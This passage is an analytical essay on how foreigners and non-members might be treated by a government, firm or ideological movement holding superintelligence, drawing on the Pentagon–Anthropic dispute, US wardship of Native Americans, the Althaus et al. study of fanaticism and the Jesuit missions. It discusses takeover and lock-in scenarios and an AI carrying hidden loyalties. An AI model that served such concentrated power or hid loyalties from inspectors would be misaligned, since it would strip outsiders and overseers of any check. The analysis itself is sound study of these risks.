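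Foreigners might want different criteria. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that other countries should ask whether a state is aggressive, because "authoritarian" describes how it treats its own people. Amodei himself thinks Chinese citizens are the most likely victims of the Chinese Communist Party's AI. The essay's objection is fair, although a government that no one at home can stop may also find it easier to start a war. Democracy at home has not reliably restrained governments abroad. Michael Doyle (1983) found that liberal states have almost never fought each other but have often fought non-liberal states. Britain and France expanded their empires while extending the vote at home. A foreigner should therefore look at how a government has treated weak countries unlike itself.

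In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes several protections for citizens. Autonomous weapons should respond to court orders and legislation, and judges might have an off switch. Governments should not use such weapons at home or buy personal data in bulk for analysis. Anyone facing legal action by the government should have AI at least as capable as the government's. These protections would have to be in place before the weapons were, because a leader with an obedient army could ignore a later law.

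Most of them would not help foreigners. Amodei accepts that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons against foreign adversaries, but sees no justification for using them against Americans.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government and Anthropic are already fighting over who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company then asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

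The negotiations failed, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in two courts, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

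The Washington majority accepted that the Pentagon had a real security concern. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing national-security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had written the law for suppliers who might sabotage a product, as a hostile state would. In her view, the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

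On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

The Pentagon has a good democratic argument. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders, and a country might reasonably not want a private company to decide which lawful operations its army can carry out. The argument is weaker if the law does not account for what the technology makes possible. Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every public conversation in the country. AI could then sort the recordings by speaker and loyalty, which was never practical before, and "all lawful purposes" might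 include that.

A supplier's refusal turned out to be a weak check. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers. Constantin also reports that a presidential memo in June required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling or altering a model that soldiers depend on. A company can still decline to sell, but it loses most of its power to object once it has sold.

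Neither side proposed to protect foreigners from surveillance. Anthropic's limit covered mass surveillance of Americans. The ban on autonomous weapons would mainly have helped people abroad, but the company defended it partly because AI was not yet reliable enough. That reason will weaken as AI improves.

### What a government might want from foreigners

A government that controlled superintelligence might disarm a foreign country as a rival, reward it as a client, manage it as a ward, or ignore it. The choice would depend mostly on what the government feared or wanted from that country.

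Client states do well for as long as they are useful. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) studied the ten temporary, two-year seats on the UN Security Council. US aid to a developing country rose by 59% while it held a seat, and fell back afterwards. Lyndon Johnson treated India as a client in 1966. He released American wheat a little at a time to make India change its farm policies, and he resented its criticism of the Vietnam War. The wheat fed Indians, but their government could not easily refuse his terms. A government with superintelligence would have little use for votes at the UN, so it might have no reason to reward many of today's clients.

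Some governments help foreigners who can offer little in return. In 2003 George W. Bush began PEPFAR, a programme that pays for HIV treatment, mostly in Africa. The US government credits it with saving 25 million lives. But in January 2025 Donald Trump froze nearly all foreign aid, with a partial exemption for HIV treatment, and within six months he had closed the main aid agency. The US government's concern for foreign patients was real, but it depended on who was president, and patients in Zambia had no vote in either decision.

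Rival countries would have the most to fear from a government that controlled superintelligence. If it could disarm them, it might do so even if it wished them well, and it might disarm other countries too.

### How fear of a rival AI leads to custody

Suppose a government has a superintelligence and wants nothing from foreigners except that they never build one. Any other country that built one could destroy that government, so the government has to decide whether to watch and restrict people who may have no plans to build one.

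Let p be the yearly chance that an unwatched country builds a dangerous rival, L the loss if it does, and m the cost of watching it. Let I be the harm that watching does to the people there, and c the government's concern for them. The government watches when

pL > m + cI

Suppose, using invented numbers, that L is 100,000, m is 10 and I is 50. If p is one in a thousand, pL is 100. A government that valued foreigners' welfare as much as its own (c = 1) would weigh that against 60 (m + cI), so it would still watch them. It would refrain only if c exceeded 1.8. If p is one in ten thousand, pL is 10, and the government leaves the country alone. But if AI then cuts the cost of watching from 10 to 1, any government with c below 0.18 starts to watch.

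A government's kindness protects foreigners best when they seem nearly harmless. Even a kind government may restrict them when the possible loss is enormous. It could also argue, perhaps correctly, that a second superintelligence would endanger them too.

How intrusive the restrictions would be depends on how hard superintelligence is to build. Leading models currently need large data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors can find. A government could monitor those data centres and leave a village in Peru alone. If better methods later allowed someone to build dangerous AI on ordinary computers, the government would have to monitor ordinary people. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by Nick Bostrom, describes an extreme case in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts a human officer if the wearer seems to be making a weapon of mass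 destruction. Bostrom estimated that this would cost less than 1% of world output. He was not recommending the system, but a frightened government might adopt it.

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a milder precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections in return for help with nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate to disarm. The nuclear powers have kept their weapons. But a member can leave with three months' notice, as North Korea did in 2003, so it can refuse inspections if it accepts the consequences. A country could leave an arrangement with a sole holder of superintelligence only if the holder allowed it.

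Amodei's defensive strategy for democracies could turn into pressure on everyone else. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members, denies them to adversaries, and makes it "less and less attractive" to stay outside. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, but they would defend each other and keep full authority over their own affairs. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. Other countries have a real choice as long as they can develop their own AI. But Amodei thinks a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A country that far behind might join because refusing would be too dangerous.

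### Wards of the United States

The United States has already governed peoples whose labour it hardly wanted. In the 1820s the Cherokees farmed land in Georgia and neighbouring states, and had a written constitution and a newspaper. White settlers wanted the land for cotton, and prospectors found gold there. Georgia declared that its laws applied to Cherokee territory, and the Cherokees asked the Supreme Court to stop it.

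In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall ruled that the Cherokees, who were not US citizens, were not a foreign state either, so the Supreme Court could not hear their case. He called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relation to the United States to that of "a ward to his guardian".

The Court took the Cherokees' side a year later in *Worcester v. Georgia*, but Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. Jackson had described moving the tribes west as a kindness that would save them from extinction. In 1838 soldiers rounded up about 16,000 Cherokees and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. Perhaps 4,000 died in the camps or on the journey.

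Wardship lasted long after the government had most of the land. The four questions about custody are easy to answer for the reservations of the 1880s. The government provided rations, often poor ones. People could not refuse its terms. It banned religious dances in 1883, and in 1893 Congress let officials withhold rations from parents who kept their children out of school. Agents expected people to get a pass before leaving. In 1879 the army arrested Standing Bear, a Ponca chief who had left without permission to bury his son, and he went free only after a federal judge ruled that he was a "person". Officials in Washington decided what was good for the people on the reservations.

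Many of those officials meant well. *The Great Father* (1984), Francis Paul Prucha's standard history of federal Indian policy, treats paternalism as the policy's constant theme and takes the reformers' good intentions seriously. Claudio Saunt's *Unworthy Republic* (2020) puts more weight on money and shows that northern investors financed speculation in the land that removal opened up. The two explanations are compatible. In 1887 the Dawes Act divided reservations into family plots, and reformers who called themselves friends of the Indian supported it because they believed private farms would civilise people. The government sold much of the remaining land. Tribal land shrank from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934.

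Citizenship did not end wardship at once. Congress made all Native Americans citizens in 1924, but Arizona's supreme court decided in 1928 that those on reservations could not vote because they were "under guardianship". It reversed itself only in 1948. The government's duties as guardian later gave tribes grounds to sue it. In 2009 it agreed to pay $3.4 billion to settle a lawsuit over money it had held in trust for Native Americans and could not account for. They won because American courts could make the government pay. The wards of a government with superintelligence could win such a case only if its AI obeyed the courts.

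A government with superintelligence might not want anyone's farmland, because it might get energy and minerals more cheaply elsewhere. But it would have a security reason to manage foreigners. Jackson had no such reason, since the Cherokees could not have threatened the United States.

### When Washington cut off foreign users

In June 2026 many foreigners learned how much their access to advanced AI depended on the US government's permission. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "whether inside or outside the United States". To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) reports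 that the company called the order disproportionate.

The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). For the two weeks or so that the restrictions lasted, foreigners had some protection because Americans had lost the models too and had reason to complain. A company that could reliably check each user's nationality would cut off only the foreigners.

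Other governments began looking for ways to depend less on the United States. Indians debated a fund of $5 billion a year to build their own AI, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026). Austria urged the European Union to explore hosting Anthropic, according to *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026).

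Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks Europeans overreacted. In his view, the order was a hasty response to a report that someone had got around a model's safeguards, and officials used export controls because they had no other tool. A government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so with less damage to its own most profitable companies. This is reassuring as long as those companies need foreign customers, but a government whose AI produced everything it wanted would lose little by cutting those customers off.

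Reiners also reports that the EU's most senior digital official went to Washington to ask for guaranteed access to American chips and models, and didn't get it. He thinks the United States should give that guarantee, partly because Europeans may otherwise turn to Chinese models that they can run themselves. If only one government had superintelligence, Europeans would have no such alternative.

### Promises to a country that cannot retaliate

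William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose in the Forethought note that countries outside a leading AI project should receive major benefits from it, along with credible reassurance that nobody will violate their sovereignty. This is largely because a country that expects to lose its independence might steal the models, attack the project or take shortcuts on safety to catch up. They also suggest that excluded countries could threaten war, or withhold equipment for making chips, to get access to the AI. MacAskill and Hadshar would still give authoritarian countries little formal power over the project.

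This gives the project a reason to make promises, but less reason to keep them once it can disarm everyone, because the countries it reassured can then no longer attack it or withhold supplies. Ukraine's experience is discouraging. In 1994 it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Ukraine might never have been able to use the weapons, because Moscow controlled the launch codes, but by giving them up it lost its bargaining power and had only the promise to rely on.

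A promise is more believable if it is difficult to break. The project could hand over some of the benefits in advance, such as power stations, medicines and AI systems that a country can run itself. A country could then keep what it had received if the project stopped providing benefits, though it could not defend them against a holder determined to take them back. The project could also admit members with different interests, so that one government would need the others' agreement before it broke a promise. This protects outsiders only if at least one member would not gain from breaking it.

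The builders could also train the AI to refuse orders that violate another country's sovereignty. This would give outsiders the strongest protection, but the AI would no longer fully obey its holder, and a government might not want such a limit on its own army. Foreign experts would have to check the AI for hidden loyalties and be present whenever anyone retrained it. Otherwise, other countries would again be relying on the government's original promise.

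Great wealth could make it easier for a government to keep its promises to other countries. A government that can get what it needs from deserts, oceans or other planets gains little by seizing a small country. But it would still fear rival AI, and it could use that fear to justify almost any intrusion. If it promises to respect other countries' sovereignty, it would therefore have to specify exactly what it may inspect, such as data centres above a certain size, and who decides when it has gone too far.

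## Judging an ideological movement

An ideological movement can care how outsiders live and what they believe even if it needs nothing from them and has no reason to fear them. A government that feared a rival superintelligence would watch a foreign country's data centres, while a movement might also want to know what people there taught their children.

Rulers have seriously harmed their own interests by acting on such wishes. Between 1609 and 1614, Philip III of Spain expelled about 300,000 Moriscos, the descendants of Muslims whom earlier rulers had forced to accept baptism. He did so even though landowners in Valencia, where Moriscos made up about a third of the population, protested that they would lose their tenants.

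Unlike most firms and governments, an ideological movement may exist solely to change how people live. We therefore have to begin with what it believes about outsiders.

### What movements ask of non-members

| What the movement asks | Example | Outcome for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | In 1502 Queen Isabella told the Muslims of Castile to accept baptism or leave | Custody |
| Submission | The Ottoman Empire let Christians and Jews keep their religion if they paid a special tax and accepted a lower legal status | Between neglect and custody |
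| Punishment | ISIS burned captives alive and published the films | Punishment |
| Removal | Nazi Germany drove Jews abroad, and later murdered six million | Exile or death |
| Welfare on members' terms | In the Irish famine of the 1840s, some Protestant missions fed Catholic children who came to Bible lessons | Custody, if there is no other food |
| Welfare on outsiders' own terms | Quakers ran soup kitchens in the same famine and set no religious conditions | Stewardship |
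| Nothing | The Druze, a religious community in the Middle East, have accepted no converts since the eleventh century | Neglect |

Several of these demands would become harsher if the movement controlled superintelligence. Castile's converts lived under the Inquisition, which relied on neighbours to report who avoided pork or washed on the wrong days. Many converts conformed in public and kept their old beliefs at home. An AI that could watch every household, and perhaps infer what people believed, would make it impossible to hide those beliefs.

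Life has often been bearable for unbelievers who submitted, because their rulers profited from their submission. Some early Muslim governors, for example, discouraged conversion because converts expected to stop paying the special tax on non-Muslims. A movement that controlled superintelligence and did not need the money would have one less reason to tolerate unbelievers.

A movement can expel people only if it has somewhere to send them. Nazi Germany pressed Jews to emigrate until October 1941, when it banned them from leaving. By then it had already begun to murder them. A movement that controlled the whole world could not send anyone abroad, so unless it set land aside for the people it wanted gone, it could only confine or kill them.

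A movement may also treat some groups of outsiders differently from others, so an outsider needs to know which group it would put her in. In July 2014, ISIS told the Christians of Mosul to convert, pay a special tax, leave or die. The next month it attacked the Yazidis, whose religion it regarded as devil worship, and killed or enslaved thousands of them.

### Three marks of fanaticism

Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, examine the worst movements on this list and what they might do with advanced AI. They define ideological fanaticism by three marks:

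1. Fanatics are absolutely certain of their beliefs and moral judgements. Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, declared that the Führer was always right.
2. They divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". The enemy may include anyone who disagrees on a single point, as when ISIS killed other Muslims for insufficient piety.
3. They are willing to use any means, including brutal violence.

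People vary in how certain they are, how much they hate and how willing they are to use violence. On this account, a movement is most dangerous when all three are strong. A Nazi who lacked certainty might change his mind, and hatred does little damage if the people who feel it refuse to use violence. Most fanatical movements include careerists and frightened conformists, and many real fanatics later reform.

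The paper studies fanaticism rather than dictatorship because dictatorship is a system of government, while fanaticism concerns what people ultimately want. In the past, a small group could do enormous harm only if it controlled a state, but a group with superintelligence might not need to control one.

One very rough estimate is that 500 million to 1 billion people hold fanatical views. It relies mainly on surveys about support for violence, many of them ten to twenty years old. In the same analysis, only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan seemed clearly governed by fanatical ideologies in early 2026. Together these countries produced about 0.5% of the world's output, so they could hardly build the leading AI themselves. A fanatical movement would be more likely to steal it, or to take over a state or company that already had it.

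A movement can lack the second mark and still be dangerous to outsiders. If it loves them and is certain that it must save them, it can take control of their lives without thinking them evil. The definition is better at identifying movements that would punish or kill people than movements that would keep them in custody.

### How much killing fanatics have done

Althaus and colleagues counted 116 episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800 that each caused more than 100,000 deaths. Together they killed 266 million people, 181 million of them in the ten worst episodes. The researchers consider fanaticism a major cause of eight of those ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and the killings under Stalin, Mao and Hitler. Of the other two, they attribute the First World War mainly to rivalry between states and the killings in Leopold's Congo mainly to greed.

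They then sorted the episodes with more than 500,000 deaths each by motive and type of government. Fanatics were responsible for 174 million of these 253 million deaths (69%), and people without fanatical motives for 40 million (16%). Totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly all of private life, caused 60% of the deaths, and democracies less than 3%.

The authors, who are not historians, acknowledge that these numbers involve many judgements. They could have counted the Second World War as one event instead of three, and their totals for some nineteenth-century episodes include deaths from hunger and disease. Other estimates of mass killing also vary widely. *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard, 2022) gives a range of 80 million to 200 million deaths since the start of the twentieth century.

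The definition of fanaticism also includes a willingness to use violence, so some link with mass killing follows from the definition itself. And the count covers only massacres, so it shows that most of the worst killing involved fanatics, but not what fraction of movements, or even of fanatical movements, go on to kill. Many people with fierce beliefs never get the power to act on them, but a holder of superintelligence would.

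Eswaran (2021) reaches a compatible result by another method in *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*. His model assumes that people want territory and that shared identity affects how much they care about others. Using data for 1800 to 2020, he finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, and that religion has a stronger effect than ethnicity. If people kill mainly to get land, a movement with all the land it wanted would have less reason to kill, though it might still care very little about the people living there.

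Leader Maynard thinks utopian zeal explains less about mass killing than many people suppose. In his view, most mass killings grow out of extreme versions of ordinary ideas about security, and the killers believe they are defending themselves. If so, a movement that nobody could threaten might become less violent, though fanatics have often imagined threats that did not exist.

### Three objections to the count

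Althaus and colleagues excluded unintended famines, which killed about 25 to 30 million people in British India and about 30 million during Mao's Great Leap Forward, a disastrous attempt to industrialise China and collectivise its farms. If we add 30 million deaths for each, the fanatics' share falls from 69% to about 56%. If we also blame fanaticism for Mao's famine, which is reasonable, the share is about 65%. Fanatics still account for most of the deaths in both cases.

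The paper argues that intentional killing shows what people ultimately want. Advanced technology could prevent hunger and disease, it argues, so the remaining harm would increasingly be deliberate. It also denies that it found fanaticism only because it looked at intentional killing, since people can kill deliberately out of greed or ambition, as Leopold's agents did.

This is a good reason to fear fanatics, but the count of intentional mass killing is a poor basis for comparing them with other holders of superintelligence. It leaves out the people who starved in Bengal under the East India Company, because their deaths don't meet its definition, so it makes firms and empires look safer than they were.

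One critic raised a second objection in the discussion of the essay. He pointed out that the Mongols tolerated many religions but still killed on a huge scale, because they wanted an empire and had a superior way of fighting. He compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would trample just as many people without the rider. He blamed unequal power instead, and wanted to spread power more widely.

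The authors replied that Genghis Khan came to believe that heaven had given him the right to rule the world, so religion may have played some part. They added that a pure conqueror would be open to compromise and would have no reason to make anyone suffer forever. They also argued that very unequal power can bring peace, citing American dominance from about 1990 to 2015.

Both sides are partly right. Spreading power would protect outsiders against every kind of holder, including one whose values later changed. But if a single holder already has superintelligence, it's too late to spread power, and what happens to outsiders depends on the holder's values. A holder who only wants to rule can stop killing once everyone submits, but one who thinks certain people should not exist has no such reason to stop.

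Critics have also asked why liberal ideas should be trusted so much. In 1965 and 1966, the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and 1 million people whom they accused of communism, with encouragement and intelligence from the United States. Liberal governments justified their part in such Cold War violence as a defence of freedom. Officials who withheld famine relief in British India were often following free-market doctrine, which they considered sound economics.

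The paper's reply is that fanatical anti-communism drove the Indonesian killings and that Americans betrayed liberal principles by supporting them. Critics object that communists make the same excuse for Stalin. Its answer is that the cases differ because Lenin's followers gave all power to one party as a matter of doctrine, while American officials had to hide what they did from Congress and the public, and their successors later released many of the documents.

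That difference is real, but it did not help the Indonesians, who could not vote in American elections. It also depends on courts, elections and a free press, all of which a holder of superintelligence might be able to ignore. So outsiders should ask the same questions about a liberal or technocratic movement as about any other. Its members may find it especially hard to notice their own dogmas if they believe they are just following the evidence.

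### Who would build a hell

Most people think wrongdoers deserve some punishment for its own sake, even if it deters nobody, a view philosophers call retributivism. Fanatics often hold an extreme version of it, in which far more people deserve punishment, and much harsher punishment. In the toy score, this extreme version counts as negative concern for the people it condemns.

To find out how common extreme retributivism is, Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They analysed 1,084 people's answers after excluding those who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave no valid age, or badly contradicted themselves about how many people deserve happiness and how many deserve endless pain.

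Their strict measure counted only people who gave all three of these answers:

- They agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. They had to choose at least 5 on a scale from 1 to 7.
- Asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, they chose "Forever", the longest option.
- They said that at least 1% of all people deserve unbearable pain forever.

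Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met this standard, compared with 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Religion cannot be the whole explanation, because China is mostly atheist or agnostic.

The paper advises caution because people answer abstract hypotheticals unreliably, and some may have read the question quickly and meant only that they strongly disapprove of evil. The samples came from paid online panels and did not represent their countries. Professional translators worked on the questions, but some words may still have meant different things in different languages.

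The strict measure makes a large difference in Pakistan. About 51% of respondents there agreed that we should create hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. These figures cover only the 13% of the original Pakistani sample that passed the checks.

The duration question had 11 options, so someone who answered all three questions at random would meet the standard about 4% of the time (3/7 × 1/11 × 0.99). Random clicking therefore probably accounts for some of the result but not most. Support for creating hell also correlated with sadism (0.25) and with several signs of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). These correlations are modest, and many respondents who liked the idea were not fanatics.

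Few of these people would torture anyone themselves. But according to the paper, a sufficiently powerful AI could make carrying out a wish as quick and abstract as answering a survey. The survey is weak evidence about what a particular leader would do, but it suggests we should not be surprised if, among any few dozen people who might control a superintelligence, several approve of eternal torment, at least in theory.

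As far as the authors know, no serious theologian has proposed that people build a hell. Christianity and Islam both reserve final judgement for God, and most believers would find the idea blasphemous. The authors worry more about someone who misreads scripture or uses it to excuse his cruelty.

### Beliefs that few ways of life satisfy

Whoever controls superintelligence and wants only wealth can get rich and leave outsiders alone. But Althaus and colleagues argue that fanatics have "fussy" preferences that only a small fraction of possible worlds would satisfy. For example, an Islamist study group in Saudi Arabia banned *The Smurfs*, and some of its members later joined al-Qaeda.

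Suppose a doctrine has a rule on each of 20 separate matters, such as food, dress, marriage and music, and each rule permits half of the ways people might otherwise choose to live. If the choices are independent, the fraction of lives it permits is

(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. A doctrine whose only rule is that nobody may torture anyone permits nearly all of them. Both movements may be equally certain and equally unwilling to compromise, but outsiders have little to fear from the second.

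Fussy preferences also make it hard to reach a bargain. People who value pleasure and people who value wisdom could share a world with plenty of both, but Nazis and Jews could not agree on a shared world, because Nazism required that there be no Jews in it. Some fanatics regard compromise as a betrayal. While most selfish people would presumably be content with a galaxy or two, a fanatic might not tolerate sin in even the most distant one. Bostrom's hope that a mildly generous investor would share a little of an enormous fortune does not apply to such a person, however rich he is.

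Fanatics would also want lock-in, meaning that their values or rule could no longer be changed. Many writers on AI hope that humanity will think carefully for a long time before it makes any irreversible choice. People who are sure they already have the truth see no point in waiting, and in their eyes every year of open debate gives others a chance to lead believers astray.

One proposed safeguard is to build an AI that does what its holder would want after learning and reflecting more. The authors doubt that this would help. They imagine the leader of a theocratic state who gets superintelligence in 2040, after a lifetime of ordering torture and executions. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to persuade him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. He might much prefer an AI that changed the world to fit his beliefs. He may also imagine a better version of himself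 as more devout rather than more open-minded.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, once suggested that a terrorist group wise enough to build an obedient superintelligence might also be wise enough to see the need for humility. One reply is that the group could steal one instead. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons, partly with stolen designs, without becoming any more tolerant.

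### Conviction and universal care

People can hold strong convictions without becoming fanatics. Althaus and colleagues give the example of Martin Luther King, whose views were radical for his time but who rejected violence, listened to evidence and worked with people of other races.

Roger Williams is a harder test, because he had political power and thought his neighbours were badly wrong. He was a strict Puritan minister, and Massachusetts banished him for his opinions. In 1636 he founded a settlement in what became Rhode Island, where people of any religion could live. Massachusetts, whose Puritans shared most of his beliefs, later hanged four Quakers. Williams detested Quaker teaching too, and spent several days in 1672 arguing against it in public. But he did not try to drive Quakers out, because he was as certain that forcing people to worship was a sin as he was that his own beliefs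 were right.

A movement that cares about everyone could help outsiders who offer it nothing in return, which a profit-seeking firm has no motive to do. Quakers and evangelical Christians led the British campaign against the Atlantic slave trade on behalf of Africans who could neither pay nor vote for them. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years. That is several times the share that most rich countries now spend on foreign aid.

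Such a movement might also keep helping outsiders for longer than a generous investor would. An investor who gives away a galaxy may feel that he has done enough, but someone who believes that every person's suffering matters equally has no reason to stop while anyone is still suffering.

The danger is that people who care this much may not leave others free to make mistakes. In the toy score, a movement with a demand for conformity of 1 would leave outsiders free only if its concern exceeded 1.4. The score also measures outsiders' welfare as they judge it themselves, but a movement that believes unbelievers will suffer forever after death may think no amount of happiness in this life could make up for leaving them alone.

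Augustine, bishop of Hippo in Roman North Africa, reasoned this way about the Donatists, a rival Christian church. He wrote in about 408 that he had once opposed forcing anyone to join his church. He changed his mind after seeing whole towns give up Donatism for fear of the emperor's laws and, as he saw it, later become grateful. He opposed executing Donatists and believed he was helping them. Later Christians used his arguments to justify much harsher persecution.

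Althaus and colleagues accept that nearly any ideology can turn fanatical, including largely benevolent ones. They mention effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and is part of their essay's intended audience. They also cite Linda Skitka and colleagues (2005), who found that people with stronger moral convictions were less tolerant and less cooperative, which suggests that conviction can be a problem for outsiders well before it becomes fanaticism.

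### The Jesuit missions in Paraguay

From 1609 until Spain expelled them in 1767, Jesuit priests ran missions among the Guaraní, an indigenous people of what is now Paraguay and neighbouring parts of Argentina and Brazil. At their height in 1732, the thirty missions had about 141,000 inhabitants. The Jesuits wanted to save Guaraní souls and cared about Guaraní lives too, so the missions are a good test of how outsiders fare under a movement that cares strongly about them and strongly demands that they conform.

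The missions did protect the Guaraní who lived in them. Spanish settlers forced other Guaraní to work for them, and slave raiders from São Paulo captured tens of thousands around 1630. The Jesuits moved some missions out of the raiders' reach and got the Crown's permission to arm the Guaraní, who defeated a large raiding party at Mbororé in 1641. Mission residents were largely exempt from labour for settlers and paid a modest tax to the king. They had workshops, herds and common stores that fed widows and orphans.

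Spain protected the Guaraní partly out of concern for them, but the Crown also needed their soldiers to defend its frontier against the Portuguese, and called on them repeatedly. Its protection might have been weaker if the frontier had been safer.

The missions also relied on compulsion. Bells or drums marked the hours of work and prayer, and officials checked who came to Mass. The Jesuits banned polygamy, which Guaraní chiefs had used to form alliances, and had people whipped for religious offences as well as for crimes. They sent parties to bring back runaways. Some Guaraní resisted from the start, and in 1628 followers of a religious leader named Ñezú killed the missionary Roque González.

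Historians now give the Guaraní a larger part in the missions' history than the Jesuits' admirers or enemies once did. Barbara Ganson, in *The Guaraní under Spanish Rule in the Río de la Plata* (2003), describes people who chose the missions for their own reasons, kept many of their customs and bargained with priests and officials. A mission of several thousand people usually had only two Jesuits, who could not have run it by force and depended on Guaraní chiefs and town councils. People left when conditions became bad enough. During the epidemics, famine and flight of the 1730s, the missions' population fell by nearly half.

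In 1750 Spain agreed to give Portugal the land of seven missions and ordered nearly 30,000 Guaraní to move. Their leaders wrote to the governor in their own language and refused. The Jesuits' superiors told the priests to make the Guaraní obey, but most Guaraní ignored the priests. In 1756 a Spanish and Portuguese army killed about 1,500 Guaraní in one battle. Spain cancelled the agreement five years later.

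The missions left the Guaraní poorly prepared to live without the Jesuits, who had always treated them as children. In more than 150 years, the Jesuits ordained no Guaraní priests, and they controlled most of the missions' outside trade. Charles III expelled the order from his empire in 1767 for reasons that had little to do with the Guaraní. According to Julia Sarreal's *The Guaraní and Their Missions* (2014), the new administrators were costly and often incompetent, the herds shrank, and by 1801 the missions' population was about half what it had been when the Jesuits left.

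Many Guaraní who left the missions found work in Spanish towns or on ranches, where their skills as carpenters, weavers or herders were useful. This suggests that some had stayed for lack of a safer alternative, and that the Jesuits had taught them things they could use elsewhere.

The missions were custody by the four questions for recognising it, though with a good deal of concern for the Guaraní. The Jesuits provided for them, punished refusal, tried to stop them leaving and decided what was good for them. For many Guaraní this was still much better than slavery, and probably better than neglect, which would have left them to the slave raiders.

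A movement with superintelligence could provide far more than the Jesuits did and protect people more reliably. But the Guaraní had some power over their priests, mainly because the Jesuits needed Guaraní chiefs to keep order and Guaraní soldiers to guard a frontier, and because people could escape to the next town. The movement would need neither chiefs nor soldiers, and nobody could escape to another town.

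### Four questions to put to any doctrine

**Are people free to leave?** East Germany's rulers claimed to be building a state for workers, but in 1961 they built a wall to stop workers from leaving. How a movement treats people who have left matters more than what it promises. A movement that lets former members keep their children, jobs and friends is more likely to let outsiders live as they choose. If it treats former members as traitors, outsiders born under its rule may never be free to leave.

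One test of an ideological movement is how it treats people who reject its teaching but still need its food. The Quakers in Ireland fed such people, and some of their rivals did not. The test is most informative when the people who refuse are rude, ungrateful or clearly making a mistake, because it is easy to respect choices one approves of.

**Can the doctrine be revised?** In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the idea that everyone should be free to choose a religion guided by reason. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared religious freedom a human right. People may live under an old rule for generations before it changes, and a movement with superintelligence might prevent the change altogether. Openness to change is also not enough to protect outsiders, since Augustine first opposed religious coercion and later defended it. The safest doctrine for outsiders would make their right to refuse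 very hard to remove and leave most of its other teachings open to argument.

**What does the movement owe to those who never join?** Some movements are kind to outsiders because they expect to win them over. In 1523 Martin Luther urged Christians to treat Jews gently, hoping that many would convert. Few did, and twenty years later he told Christian rulers to burn synagogues and destroy Jews' houses. A movement should be able to say what it will provide for people who are still unbelievers in a hundred years, and whether their children will get it too.

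## Testing the verdict against time, the leader's character and the AI's own

A firm, government or movement that controlled superintelligence might keep that control for centuries. Its leaders would differ in temperament, its purposes might change, and it would take advice from an AI with a character of its own. Any of these could affect outsiders more than the kind of organisation that first held power.

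### Whether secure power makes people kinder

In 2026 Seth Herd and the pseudonymous writer cousin_it debated what would happen if a superintelligence obeyed one person or a few. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, each revising his statement in response to the other's. After about ten rounds they published, still in disagreement. Neither wants anyone to build an obedient superintelligence, and they would prefer one that follows human morality, or none at all.

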